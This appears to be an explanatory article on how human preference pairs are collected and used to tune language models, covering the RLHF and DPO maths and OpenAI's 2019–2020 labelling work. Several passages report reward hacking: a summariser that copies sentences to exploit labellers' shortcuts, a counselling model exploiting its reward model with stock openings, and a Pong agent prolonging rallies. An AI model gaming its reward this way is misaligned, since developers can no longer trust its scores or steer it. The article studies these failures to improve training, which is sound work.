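# Collecting human preference pairs from a reference model's samples, and how the labelling protocol affects the tuned model

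## How a preference dataset is made and what it trains

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and so to every possible response to a prompt. Preference tuning uses human choices to shift those probabilities. A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair, and a preference dataset is a large collection of these pairs.

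Developers usually start preference tuning after they have trained the model to predict ordinary text and then trained it further on example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An SFT model can already answer questions. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preference tuning mostly adds style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". The book's title is also the usual name for the best-known form of preference tuning, often shortened to RLHF.

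Training normally starts with two copies of the SFT model. One stays fixed as the reference model, and the other, the policy, changes during training.

### The basic protocol

In its simplest form, the collection of one pair runs as follows.

1. A program draws a prompt from a prepared set. The prompt may be a single question or a whole conversation up to the user's latest message.
2. The reference model answers the prompt twice. It picks each piece of text at random according to its probabilities, so the two responses usually differ.
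3. The program puts the responses in random order and shows them to a labeller, the person who will make the choice.
4. The labeller reads both and picks one.
5. The program stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does the moon change shape?" One response gives a wrong explanation, that the Earth's shadow falls across the moon, in friendly and vivid language. The other explains in two dry sentences that we see a varying share of the moon's sunlit half. The labeller picks the dry one because it is right. The stored pair contains the two texts and the choice but not the reason, so the training program cannot determine from this pair alone whether the labeller chose the response for its accuracy, dryness or brevity. Separating the effects of these features requires many pairs in which they don't always occur together.

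A "chosen" response isn't necessarily correct. If both responses had given the Earth's shadow as the cause, the labeller would still have picked one. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that a model can learn from well-labelled pairs even when every response is wrong.

Randomizing the order of the two responses prevents labellers who favour whichever they read first from giving one source a consistent advantage. This matters when the responses come from different models or settings. Two independent samples from one model with the same settings are already in random order.

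### Why people compare instead of writing or scoring

A model can also be trained to imitate good responses written by people. However, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Someone who could not write a good sonnet can often say which of two is better. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also includes an example of what to avoid.

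People use rating scales differently, which makes separate scores for each response, say from 1 to 5, hard to compare, even though they look more informative than a choice between two responses. One labeller's 3 is another's 4, and the same labeller may grow stricter over an afternoon. Choosing between two responses doesn't require a shared zero point. Training labellers to a common standard does not reliably remove the differences in how they score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated model responses with a shared, calibrated rubric.

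In a comparison, the labeller must read two texts to give a single binary answer, and that answer does not show whether the chosen response was excellent or merely less bad. Some projects recover some of the missing information by also asking for preference strength, meaning how much better the chosen response is.

### From choices to scores

To train on choices, one needs an assumption about how choices relate to quality. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and takes the probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ to be

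$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the labeller has a 50% chance of picking either one. A score difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring response, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

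The assumption is strong. It implies that if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time, whatever the three texts are. Each response also gets a single score for all labellers. If half of them want long answers and half want short ones, length has no effect on the score, just as if nobody cared about it.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores from the dataset. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises

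$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and the average runs over all pairs. If the reward model puts the chosen response 1 point ahead, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If it puts the chosen response 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order. According to Lambert, the usual practice is a single pass over the data, since further passes overfit.

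### From scores to a tuned model

The obvious next step would be to train the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highest. But the reward model has seen only a narrow range of text, and outside it the scores can be nonsense. So developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

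Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses among those the reward model scores accurately. It also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

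The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A little rearrangement shows that the objective equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is thus the reference model with every response reweighted by its score.

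Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over all possible responses. Most early work therefore approximated $\pi^*$ iteratively. In each round, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the trial. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts by solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the score:

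$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Put what remains into the reward-model loss, with the policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

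The moon pair can serve as an example again, with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented natural log-probabilities. The reference model assigns −42 to the chosen, accurate response and −38 to the rejected, mistaken one, so before tuning the mistaken response is about 55 times more probable.

| State of the policy | Chosen | Rejected | Shift of chosen | Shift of rejected | Implied chance of the choice | Loss |
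|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Later, case 1 | −40 | −41 | +2 | −3 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Later, case 2 | −44 | −45 | −2 | −7 | 62% | 0.47 |

At the start, the policy equals the reference model and both shifts are zero. In case 1, the chosen response's shift is +2 and the rejected one's is -3. The loss multiplies the difference, 5, by 0.1 and applies the logistic function, which gives 62%. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on this update shrinks as the difference between the shifts grows, from 0.50 at the start to 0.38 in case 1.

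Case 2 has the same loss, but the accurate answer is less probable than before tuning, because the loss constrains only the gap. Lambert reports that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further, and that the lost probability may go to text that appears nowhere in the dataset. He suggests this may be one reason methods that generate new responses during training can do better than plain DPO.

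### Why the responses come from the reference model

The first reason to sample from the reference model is that it makes the reward model's scores more reliable early in policy training. The policy starts as the reference model, so the first responses to be scored resemble the ones people labelled. The scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model, so some teams collect new labels on responses from later versions of the policy. Researchers call data on-policy when the responses come from the model they are tuning, or a recent version of it, and off-policy when other models wrote them.

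The other reason is that the policy can learn more from labels on responses it might produce itself. When both responses come from the model being tuned, it already produces each with some frequency, which tuning can raise or lower. Two responses from a much stronger model may differ only on a fine point that never comes up in the policy's own responses, and the policy learns little from a comparison of two mistakes it never makes. Lambert names cost and the need for on-policy responses as the two main difficulties of preference data, though he acknowledges that this need is poorly documented in public sources. Rafailov and colleagues included the same sampling step in DPO, along with a substitute for it when the dataset is borrowed.

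Sampling from the reference model produces few useful comparisons for behaviour the model rarely shows. Suppose a model asks a sensible clarifying question in 2% of its responses to vague prompts, and the developers want it to do so far more often. For two independent samples, the chance that exactly one contains such a question is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%. Out of 10,000 labelled pairs, about 392 let a labeller prefer a response with a clarifying question to one without. In about 9,600 pairs neither response contains one, and in about four both do.

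Drawing more responses raises the chance that at least one contains the clarifying question, to 14.9% with 8 draws ($1 - 0.98^8$). But then someone has to read all eight responses, or a reward model has to filter them first, as in best-of-N selection, which keeps the response judged best out of N.

Rare responses are a much smaller problem for the training objective than for the labelling. If the reward model scores a clarifying question 1 point higher than other responses and $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the question's odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises its share from 2% to 13%. This happens only if the reward model has learned from the labels to give the extra point. A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its score.

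### What collection efforts vary

Real projects depart from the basic protocol in six main ways.

- The source of the responses. Both may come from the reference model, or from several versions of it, from other companies' models, or from people.
- The number of responses on the screen. Two is standard. Four or more yield several pairs from one reading, but the labeller has more to hold in mind.
- The answer scale. Labellers may simply pick a winner, or mark a point on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An odd number of points allows a tie and an even number forces a choice. Many teams collect graded answers and then train only on the direction.
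- The instructions. These range from "pick the one you like" to long documents that settle whether, for example, accuracy outranks politeness.
- The labellers, who may be contractors, crowdworkers, specialists such as doctors and programmers, or the users of a product.
- The timing. In single-round collection people label samples of the original model only. Batched collection alternates large rounds of labelling with retraining, and in continuous collection labelling goes on while the policy trains. (Papers use "offline" and "online" for these loosely and in conflicting senses.)

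Lambert describes a smaller commercial contract as six weekly deliveries for around half a million dollars. In that example, the buyer and vendor spend the first weeks calibrating, and the buyer expects to throw out much of the early data. A team that wants labels on its newest model must have that model ready on the vendor's schedule.

The choice of which pairs to label can change the tuned model even when the number of labels stays the same. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-2-large, an old and small model, was trained with DPO on film reviews using only 175 comparisons. The policy reached a better balance of reward against KL divergence when a statistical design selected the comparisons than when the experimenters took the first 175 on the list. The reward came from an automatic score, not from human readers.

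### Three measures of effect

Three different numbers can stand behind the claim that one protocol works better than another.

The agreement rate is how often two people who judge the same comparison make the same choice. It means little without the number of options, because two labellers who guess at random agree half the time when there are two options and a fifth of the time when there are five. High agreement shows that the task is clear to the labellers, but they may still be wrong, since a shared bias toward long answers would also raise agreement. Low agreement can occur even when labellers are careful. Under Bradley-Terry, two careful people will agree only 61% of the time on a pair with a score difference of 1.

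Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Disagreement among labellers limits this accuracy. When the scores of two responses differ by 1, even a perfect reward model would match only 73% of individual choices.

Human preference is the most direct measure of whether tuning achieved its purpose. People compare the tuned model's responses with those of the model before tuning, or of a rival, without knowing which model wrote which. If they prefer the tuned model to the earlier one 50% of the time, tuning made no overall difference to them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small test in which three non-expert annotators compared a model's responses to 150 prompts before and after training. The responses were anonymous and in random order. The paper reports the annotators'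 majority verdict separately from that of four AI judges. Such tests are slow and expensive, and the result depends on the prompts and on who does the judging.

A reward model's test accuracy and the scores it gives cannot simply replace an outside evaluation of the tuned model. Baldo and colleagues trained a model for clinical counselling against a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations. The reward-model score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations marked by an AI judge, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then about 60% of the model's replies began with the word "Okay". The researchers added some 15,000 pairs aimed at the habits the policy had exploited to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy only rose from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a policy trained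 against it also learned to exploit it, mostly through new habits. A test set of ordinary pairs does not contain the odd text that a policy produces when it is heavily optimised for high scores.

The measures can even rank datasets in opposite orders. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which two responses to show an AI judge. DPO on pairs chosen by a method named DeltaQwen raised the average over four benchmarks by 0.137, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. But a reward model trained on the DeltaQwen pairs gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 0.278 for one trained on random pairs. Whether the same reversal occurs with human labels is an open question, but the result is reason enough to ask which measures improved whenever someone claims an improvement.

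### Human labels in 2026

Developers have partly replaced human choices with cheaper signals. According to Baldo and colleagues, the standard reward for mathematics and code is an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program's tests. For open-ended tasks, many developers have an AI judge mark each response against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. AI judges also produce most of the popular datasets for DPO. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI label at less than a cent.

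Developers still use human labellers where nobody can check the answer or write down fully what makes it good. Baldo and colleagues study two such cases, counselling and fiction, and argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Some AI judges also depend on human labels. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model that writes out its judgements, and draws part of its training data from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which professional annotators compared responses and gave reasons. The method's developers then check the quality of the judgements against a held-out part of HelpSteer3. NVIDIA, which produced HelpSteer3, mixes human preferences with AI feedback to train its own models.

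Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but pass systematic biases on to the model. This may well be why large developers still pay human labellers, but it is hard to verify from outside because developers of the leading models don't publish their balance of human and AI labels. Lambert also knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

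## GPT-2 in 2019: samples from the original model against samples from the updated one

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tried the basic protocol on GPT-2, a pretrained model that could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They used human choices to tune the model, and also tested whether the timing of the labels matters. In some runs the labellers judged only samples from the original model, and in others they kept judging new samples from the policy as it trained.

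### Four samples and one choice

The team set four tasks. In two, the model continued a short excerpt from a book, and labellers picked the continuation that was most "positive and happy" or most "vividly descriptive". In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

For the style tasks, the reference model was GPT-2 with further training on books. For the summaries, it was plain GPT-2, with "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") added after the text to prompt a summary. This model had not been trained on example summaries, and its samples were poor. When the authors checked its summaries of 30 Reddit posts, only 6 stuck to what the post said.

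For each prompt the reference model produced four responses, and a labeller picked the best. The team stored the prompt, the four texts and the choice. The reward model's loss extends the Bradley-Terry loss to four options:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right],$$

where $y_b$ is the response that the labeller picked. With two options, the fraction reduces to the logistic function of the score difference. If all four responses have equal scores, each has a 25% chance of being the pick. A response that scores 1 point above three equal rivals has a 48% chance.

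Showing four options instead of two reduces the reading per comparison. A Reddit post could run to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and a summary to 75. A labeller who compares two full-length summaries of the longest post reads 650 tokens to pick one summary over another. With four summaries, the labeller reads 800 tokens, only 23% more, and picks one over three others. The order of those three remains unknown.

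An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which differed between labellers, as such ratings usually do. Scores also drifted as the policy changed and labellers adjusted to its new samples. When many scores clustered around values such as 7 and 8, careless labellers could pass the quality checks with simple strategies.

OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For each task, OpenAI gave Scale a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 comparisons that its own researchers had labelled. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers. It then mixed comparisons on which several of them agreed into its freelancers' work as test questions, so that it could remove freelancers who did badly.

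### The same number of labels on two schedules

In a single-round run, the team collected all the labels, trained the reward model in one pass and froze it. They then tuned the policy using PPO with a KL penalty, on two million sampled responses.

A continuous run began with an initial set of $N_0$ labels and gathered the rest during PPO. Before the policy could produce its $n$-th response, the team needed

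$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\Big)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N$ is the final total. This schedule puts most of the labelling early. Halfway through training, the labellers have already supplied three quarters of the labels that come after the initial set. If they fell behind, training paused. The team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from the original GPT-2 and using every label collected so far.

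To compare two finished models, the team took 1,024 prompts and had three labellers judge the responses to each. The majority decided.

| Task | Labels per model | Preferred continuous | Preferred single-round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

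On the style tasks, the timing of sample collection made no visible difference. Labellers preferred the single-round model to the original 88% of the time for positive continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. Models trained on 20,000 labels did hardly better than those trained on 5,000. The model trained on 5,000 human labels won 77% of comparisons with a model tuned against an automatic classifier of positive and negative product reviews.

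Continuous collection won on summaries, but the margin is unclear. The paper gives its share on Reddit as 71% in the introduction and 64% elsewhere, and does not explain the difference. The limited number of test prompts adds an uncertainty of about 3 points either way, so both figures are still well above the 50% that would indicate a tie.

Chance variation in training is a bigger worry. Two PPO runs with the same settings can produce different models, and repeating runs with human labellers was expensive. Continuous collection led on ROUGE by 3 points on news and by only 0.1 on Reddit. ROUGE automatically measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues warn that differences between training runs may account for most of the news gap. Their warning is about ROUGE, but it also applies to the human judgements. On Reddit, the continuous model with 60,000 labels beat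 one with 15,000 by 79% to 21%, yet lost to one with 30,000 by 60% to 40%. The extra labels are unlikely to have done that much harm, so chance alone can probably move a result 10 points away from a tie.

Still, continuous collection won on both summary datasets, and the authors found many inaccurate summaries when they read the single-round model's output themselves, so a real advantage seems likely. OpenAI released code only for single-round collection, and in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face set out to reproduce the results on the style tasks, where timing had made no difference.

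### Why labels on old samples go out of date

The paper suggests that the mechanism is distribution shift, meaning that the reward model learns from one range of texts and then scores another. Suppose that among the original model's rambling summaries, those that mention people from the post are usually better. The reward model learns to score such mentions highly. The policy then fills its summaries with names, often in the wrong roles, and still receives high scores because the dataset contains no labels on texts like these. If labellers judge these new summaries, they reject them, and the next reward model gives such summaries lower scores.

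*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already reported this effect in programs that learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots. In this test, a program that knew the true score supplied the labels in place of a person. When the labels came only from the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, and the Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

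The style tasks may have been unaffected by the problem because they are easy to judge. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. A reward model that reliably recognises cheerful text will probably still do so when the tuned policy produces it.

More labels on the original samples would not necessarily help, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show. No reward model matches human judgement on every possible text, so training finds the best fit to the texts in the dataset. The best fit to the reference model's samples is generally not the best fit to the tuned policy's samples, even with unlimited labels. Their remedy keeps the old pairs but gives each one a weight in the loss:

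$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce than the original model was get more weight. If tuning has doubled the probability of each response, the pair gets four times the weight.

In a toy problem where the reward model's accuracy could be measured directly, that accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point. The next experiment used Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, a small open model, and a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Summaries from ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and the paper's full method raised this to 73.6% without any new labels.

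The reweighting probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from a recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers also flattened the weights drastically, raising them to the power 0.001, to keep a few pairs from dominating. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for distribution shift than the headline gain suggests.

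### What the labels taught

The tuned summarisers mostly copied sentences from the source text. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the project, gives the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source, and the copying rates below are calculated from those figures. The authors judged accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset.

| Model | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
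|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 tuned on 60,000 choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT, then 60,000 choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Labellers preferred the tuned copying model's summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. But they preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source text to the tuned model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

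The tuned model varied what it copied. 28% of its summaries of Reddit posts began with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The original model also skipped such openings, so the tuned model may not have learned this from the human labels.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to mark down claims that did not appear in the text, but did not tell them to mark down copying. A sentence copied whole from a post is usually still accurate. The original model copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so labellers rewarded those samples and tuning made copying more common. The accuracy counts in the table fit this explanation.

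But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the authors considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The other explanation is that labellers were in a hurry. Checking that a sentence appears in the post takes much less time than judging whether a summary covers the main points. OpenAI describes the labellers' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

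This also complicates the comparison of schedules. Only 4% of sentences in the original model's Reddit summaries were copies, so labellers in a single round had few chances to reward copying. In a continuous run, the samples contain more copies as the policy learns to copy, which gives labellers more chances to reward them. Some of the advantage of continuous collection may therefore have come from learning the labellers' shortcut more thoroughly. The final evaluation could not expose this because it used the same pool of labellers as the training, a practice the paper itself calls "perilous".

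The choice of reference model also had a large effect. When the team started from a model that had supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries, training on 60,000 labeller choices produced copying rates of only 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. This model had the best ROUGE scores of those the team trained, but labellers preferred the copying model to it by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news.

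### How often people agreed

Even people who knew the task well often disagreed about which of four samples was best. Two authors made the same choice about 60% of the time, on both positive continuations and Reddit summaries, where random guessing would give 25%. The main text gives the agreement between authors and Scale's labellers as 38% on positive continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix instead lists 38% and 46% as the agreement between labellers, and gives 44% and 38% for authors with labellers.

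If one of the four responses really is best, and people who miss it choose evenly among the other three, then two people who agree 60% of the time each find the best response about 76% of the time. At 38% agreement, each finds it about 56% of the time, so the labels are informative but contain many errors.

According to the appendix, the labellers agreed with each other on Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the authors. Labellers who all used the same shortcut would produce that pattern, but the evidence is thin because the margins of error are 2 and 5 points and the comparisons used samples from the original model, which rarely copied.

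Some of the disagreement between labellers comes from the task itself. They may have to choose between an accurate summary that misses the main point and a complete one that gets a name wrong. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests asking people to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, since two labellers who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are faults.

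### The cost of labelling during training

Continuous collection made the software much more complicated. Sampling, labelling, reward-model training and PPO had to run as one system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.

It also slowed the research. The team could not easily change one part, such as the reward model, and test it alone. They often had to switch back to single-round training to find and fix a fault, then reconnect everything.

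Using samples from the updated model did the most damage to quality control. Scale had to return labels about 30 minutes after the model produced the samples, so by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers. The hidden test questions also became easier to recognise, because they used samples from the original model while the real questions used samples from the updated one, which grew less and less like it. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives this rushed checking as the reason the copying shortcut wasn't noticed in time.

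In a separate accident, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write only those, in fluent English, while the researchers were asleep. They propose letting any labeller halt training, much as workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

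The team had expected continuous collection to be essential, so it gathered even the single-round labels on the same rushed schedule. This removed the main practical advantage of single-round collection, which is having time to check labels before using them. With more careful checking, the single-round summaries might have come closer to the continuous ones.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batched collection was the best compromise. They would freeze the reward model during each round of tuning and retrain it between rounds on all the labels so far. Labellers would still see recent samples, but the team would have time to check their work and could test each part separately. OpenAI used batches in its next summarisation project.

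Later simulations support keeping the old labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and tuning on a small model, with a larger reward model as the labeller. Training on the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from every round. The policy exploited errors in the reward model less over successive rounds but did not stop, and most methods gained little after the third round.

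Continuous updating is still used. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind update the reward model and the policy as choices arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their Gemma models matched single-round training on 200,000. However, their algorithm also uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration, and adds a small positive nudge to each reward signal. The tenfold saving in labels may be due as much to these changes as to the timing of the updates.

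## OpenAI's summaries and InstructGPT: trained labellers, batches and rankings

OpenAI's next summarisation project collected labels in batches, as the GPT-2 team had recommended, and its researchers worked much more closely with the labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tuned models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI then extended the method to written instructions of all kinds with InstructGPT, a tuned version of its large language model GPT-3. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked up to nine responses at once.

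### Pairs from many sources

The summarisation team first fine-tuned a model on Reddit posts that included short summaries by their writers. This supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model served as the reference model and supplied the first samples. Labellers compared two summaries at a time, whereas the GPT-2 team had shown its labellers four samples.

The researchers sent labellers a large batch of pairs, trained a new reward model on all the labels so far, and tuned a policy against it with PPO. Later batches included samples from that policy. The paper calls this batched collection "offline", although labellers saw samples from updated models.

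OpenAI's researchers had no fixed plan for which models to sample from, and chose what seemed best at the time. They trained four generations of reward models, on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and finally 64,700 comparisons. The public dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. The totals below are sums from the paper's list of sources for the final reward models.

| What the labeller compared | Comparisons | Share |
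|---|---|---|
| A human-written summary and a model's summary | 28,242 | 44% |
| Two samples from the same supervised model | 17,783 | 27% |
| Two samples from the same PPO policy | 8,665 | 13% |
| Other pairs of model summaries | 10,019 | 15% |

Only the second row matches the basic protocol. The last row includes many best-of-N summaries, which a reward model had picked from up to 512 samples from a supervised model.

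Pairs with a human summary on one side are among the easiest to judge, because the two texts usually differ more than two samples from one model do. But the reward model may learn less from them about how to rank the policy's own samples. If Reddit users write more casually than the model and labellers prefer the users' summaries for other reasons, the reward model can also learn to score casual style higher.

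### Training and checking the labellers

Before hiring many labellers, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labellers and drafted instructions. They recruited the rest through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers did a paid trial in which, for some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

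Labellers earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished, so they had less reason to take shortcuts like the one that had rewarded copied sentences in 2019.

For each comparison, the labeller first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. A summary like "He told him he was leaving" may look clear only to someone who has just read the post and knows who left. The labeller then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The reward model's loss used only which summary the labeller preferred, not how confident they were.

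The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision, and matching its style. According to the instructions, no firm rule could settle every trade-off, and labellers should learn through practice and feedback.

The researchers kept checking labellers' work throughout the project. They drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's tasks from a shared pool so they could see who disagreed with whom and show labellers those cases. They also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

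OpenAI included comparisons between the supervised model's samples and human summaries in most batches to detect changes in the labellers' standards. Because these two sources did not change, a shift in how often labellers preferred one over the other would probably have reflected a change in their standards, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

### How far the labellers agreed

On pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

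The figures still look much better than those for GPT-2. The 2019 rates are for choices among four options, so they can't be compared directly with the 2020 rates. But on Reddit summaries, the 2019 labellers' agreement rate was at least 14 points below the researchers' rate of agreement with each other, while the 2020 labellers' rate was no lower than the researchers'.

The 77% figure covers only one kind of pair. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest ones. The hardest comparisons were between two samples from the same PPO policy, and even researchers agreed on these only about 65% of the time.

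A tuned policy's samples are the most useful for correcting the reward model, but also the hardest to compare. On pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter tuned model, two labellers agreed just 60% of the time, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry model predicts about the same rate of agreement between careful labellers when the two samples' scores differ by 1.

Collecting several labels per comparison would reduce the noise. Where the team had enough labels, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But the team usually collected only one label each to cover more comparisons.

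Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

### What the tuned summarisers gained

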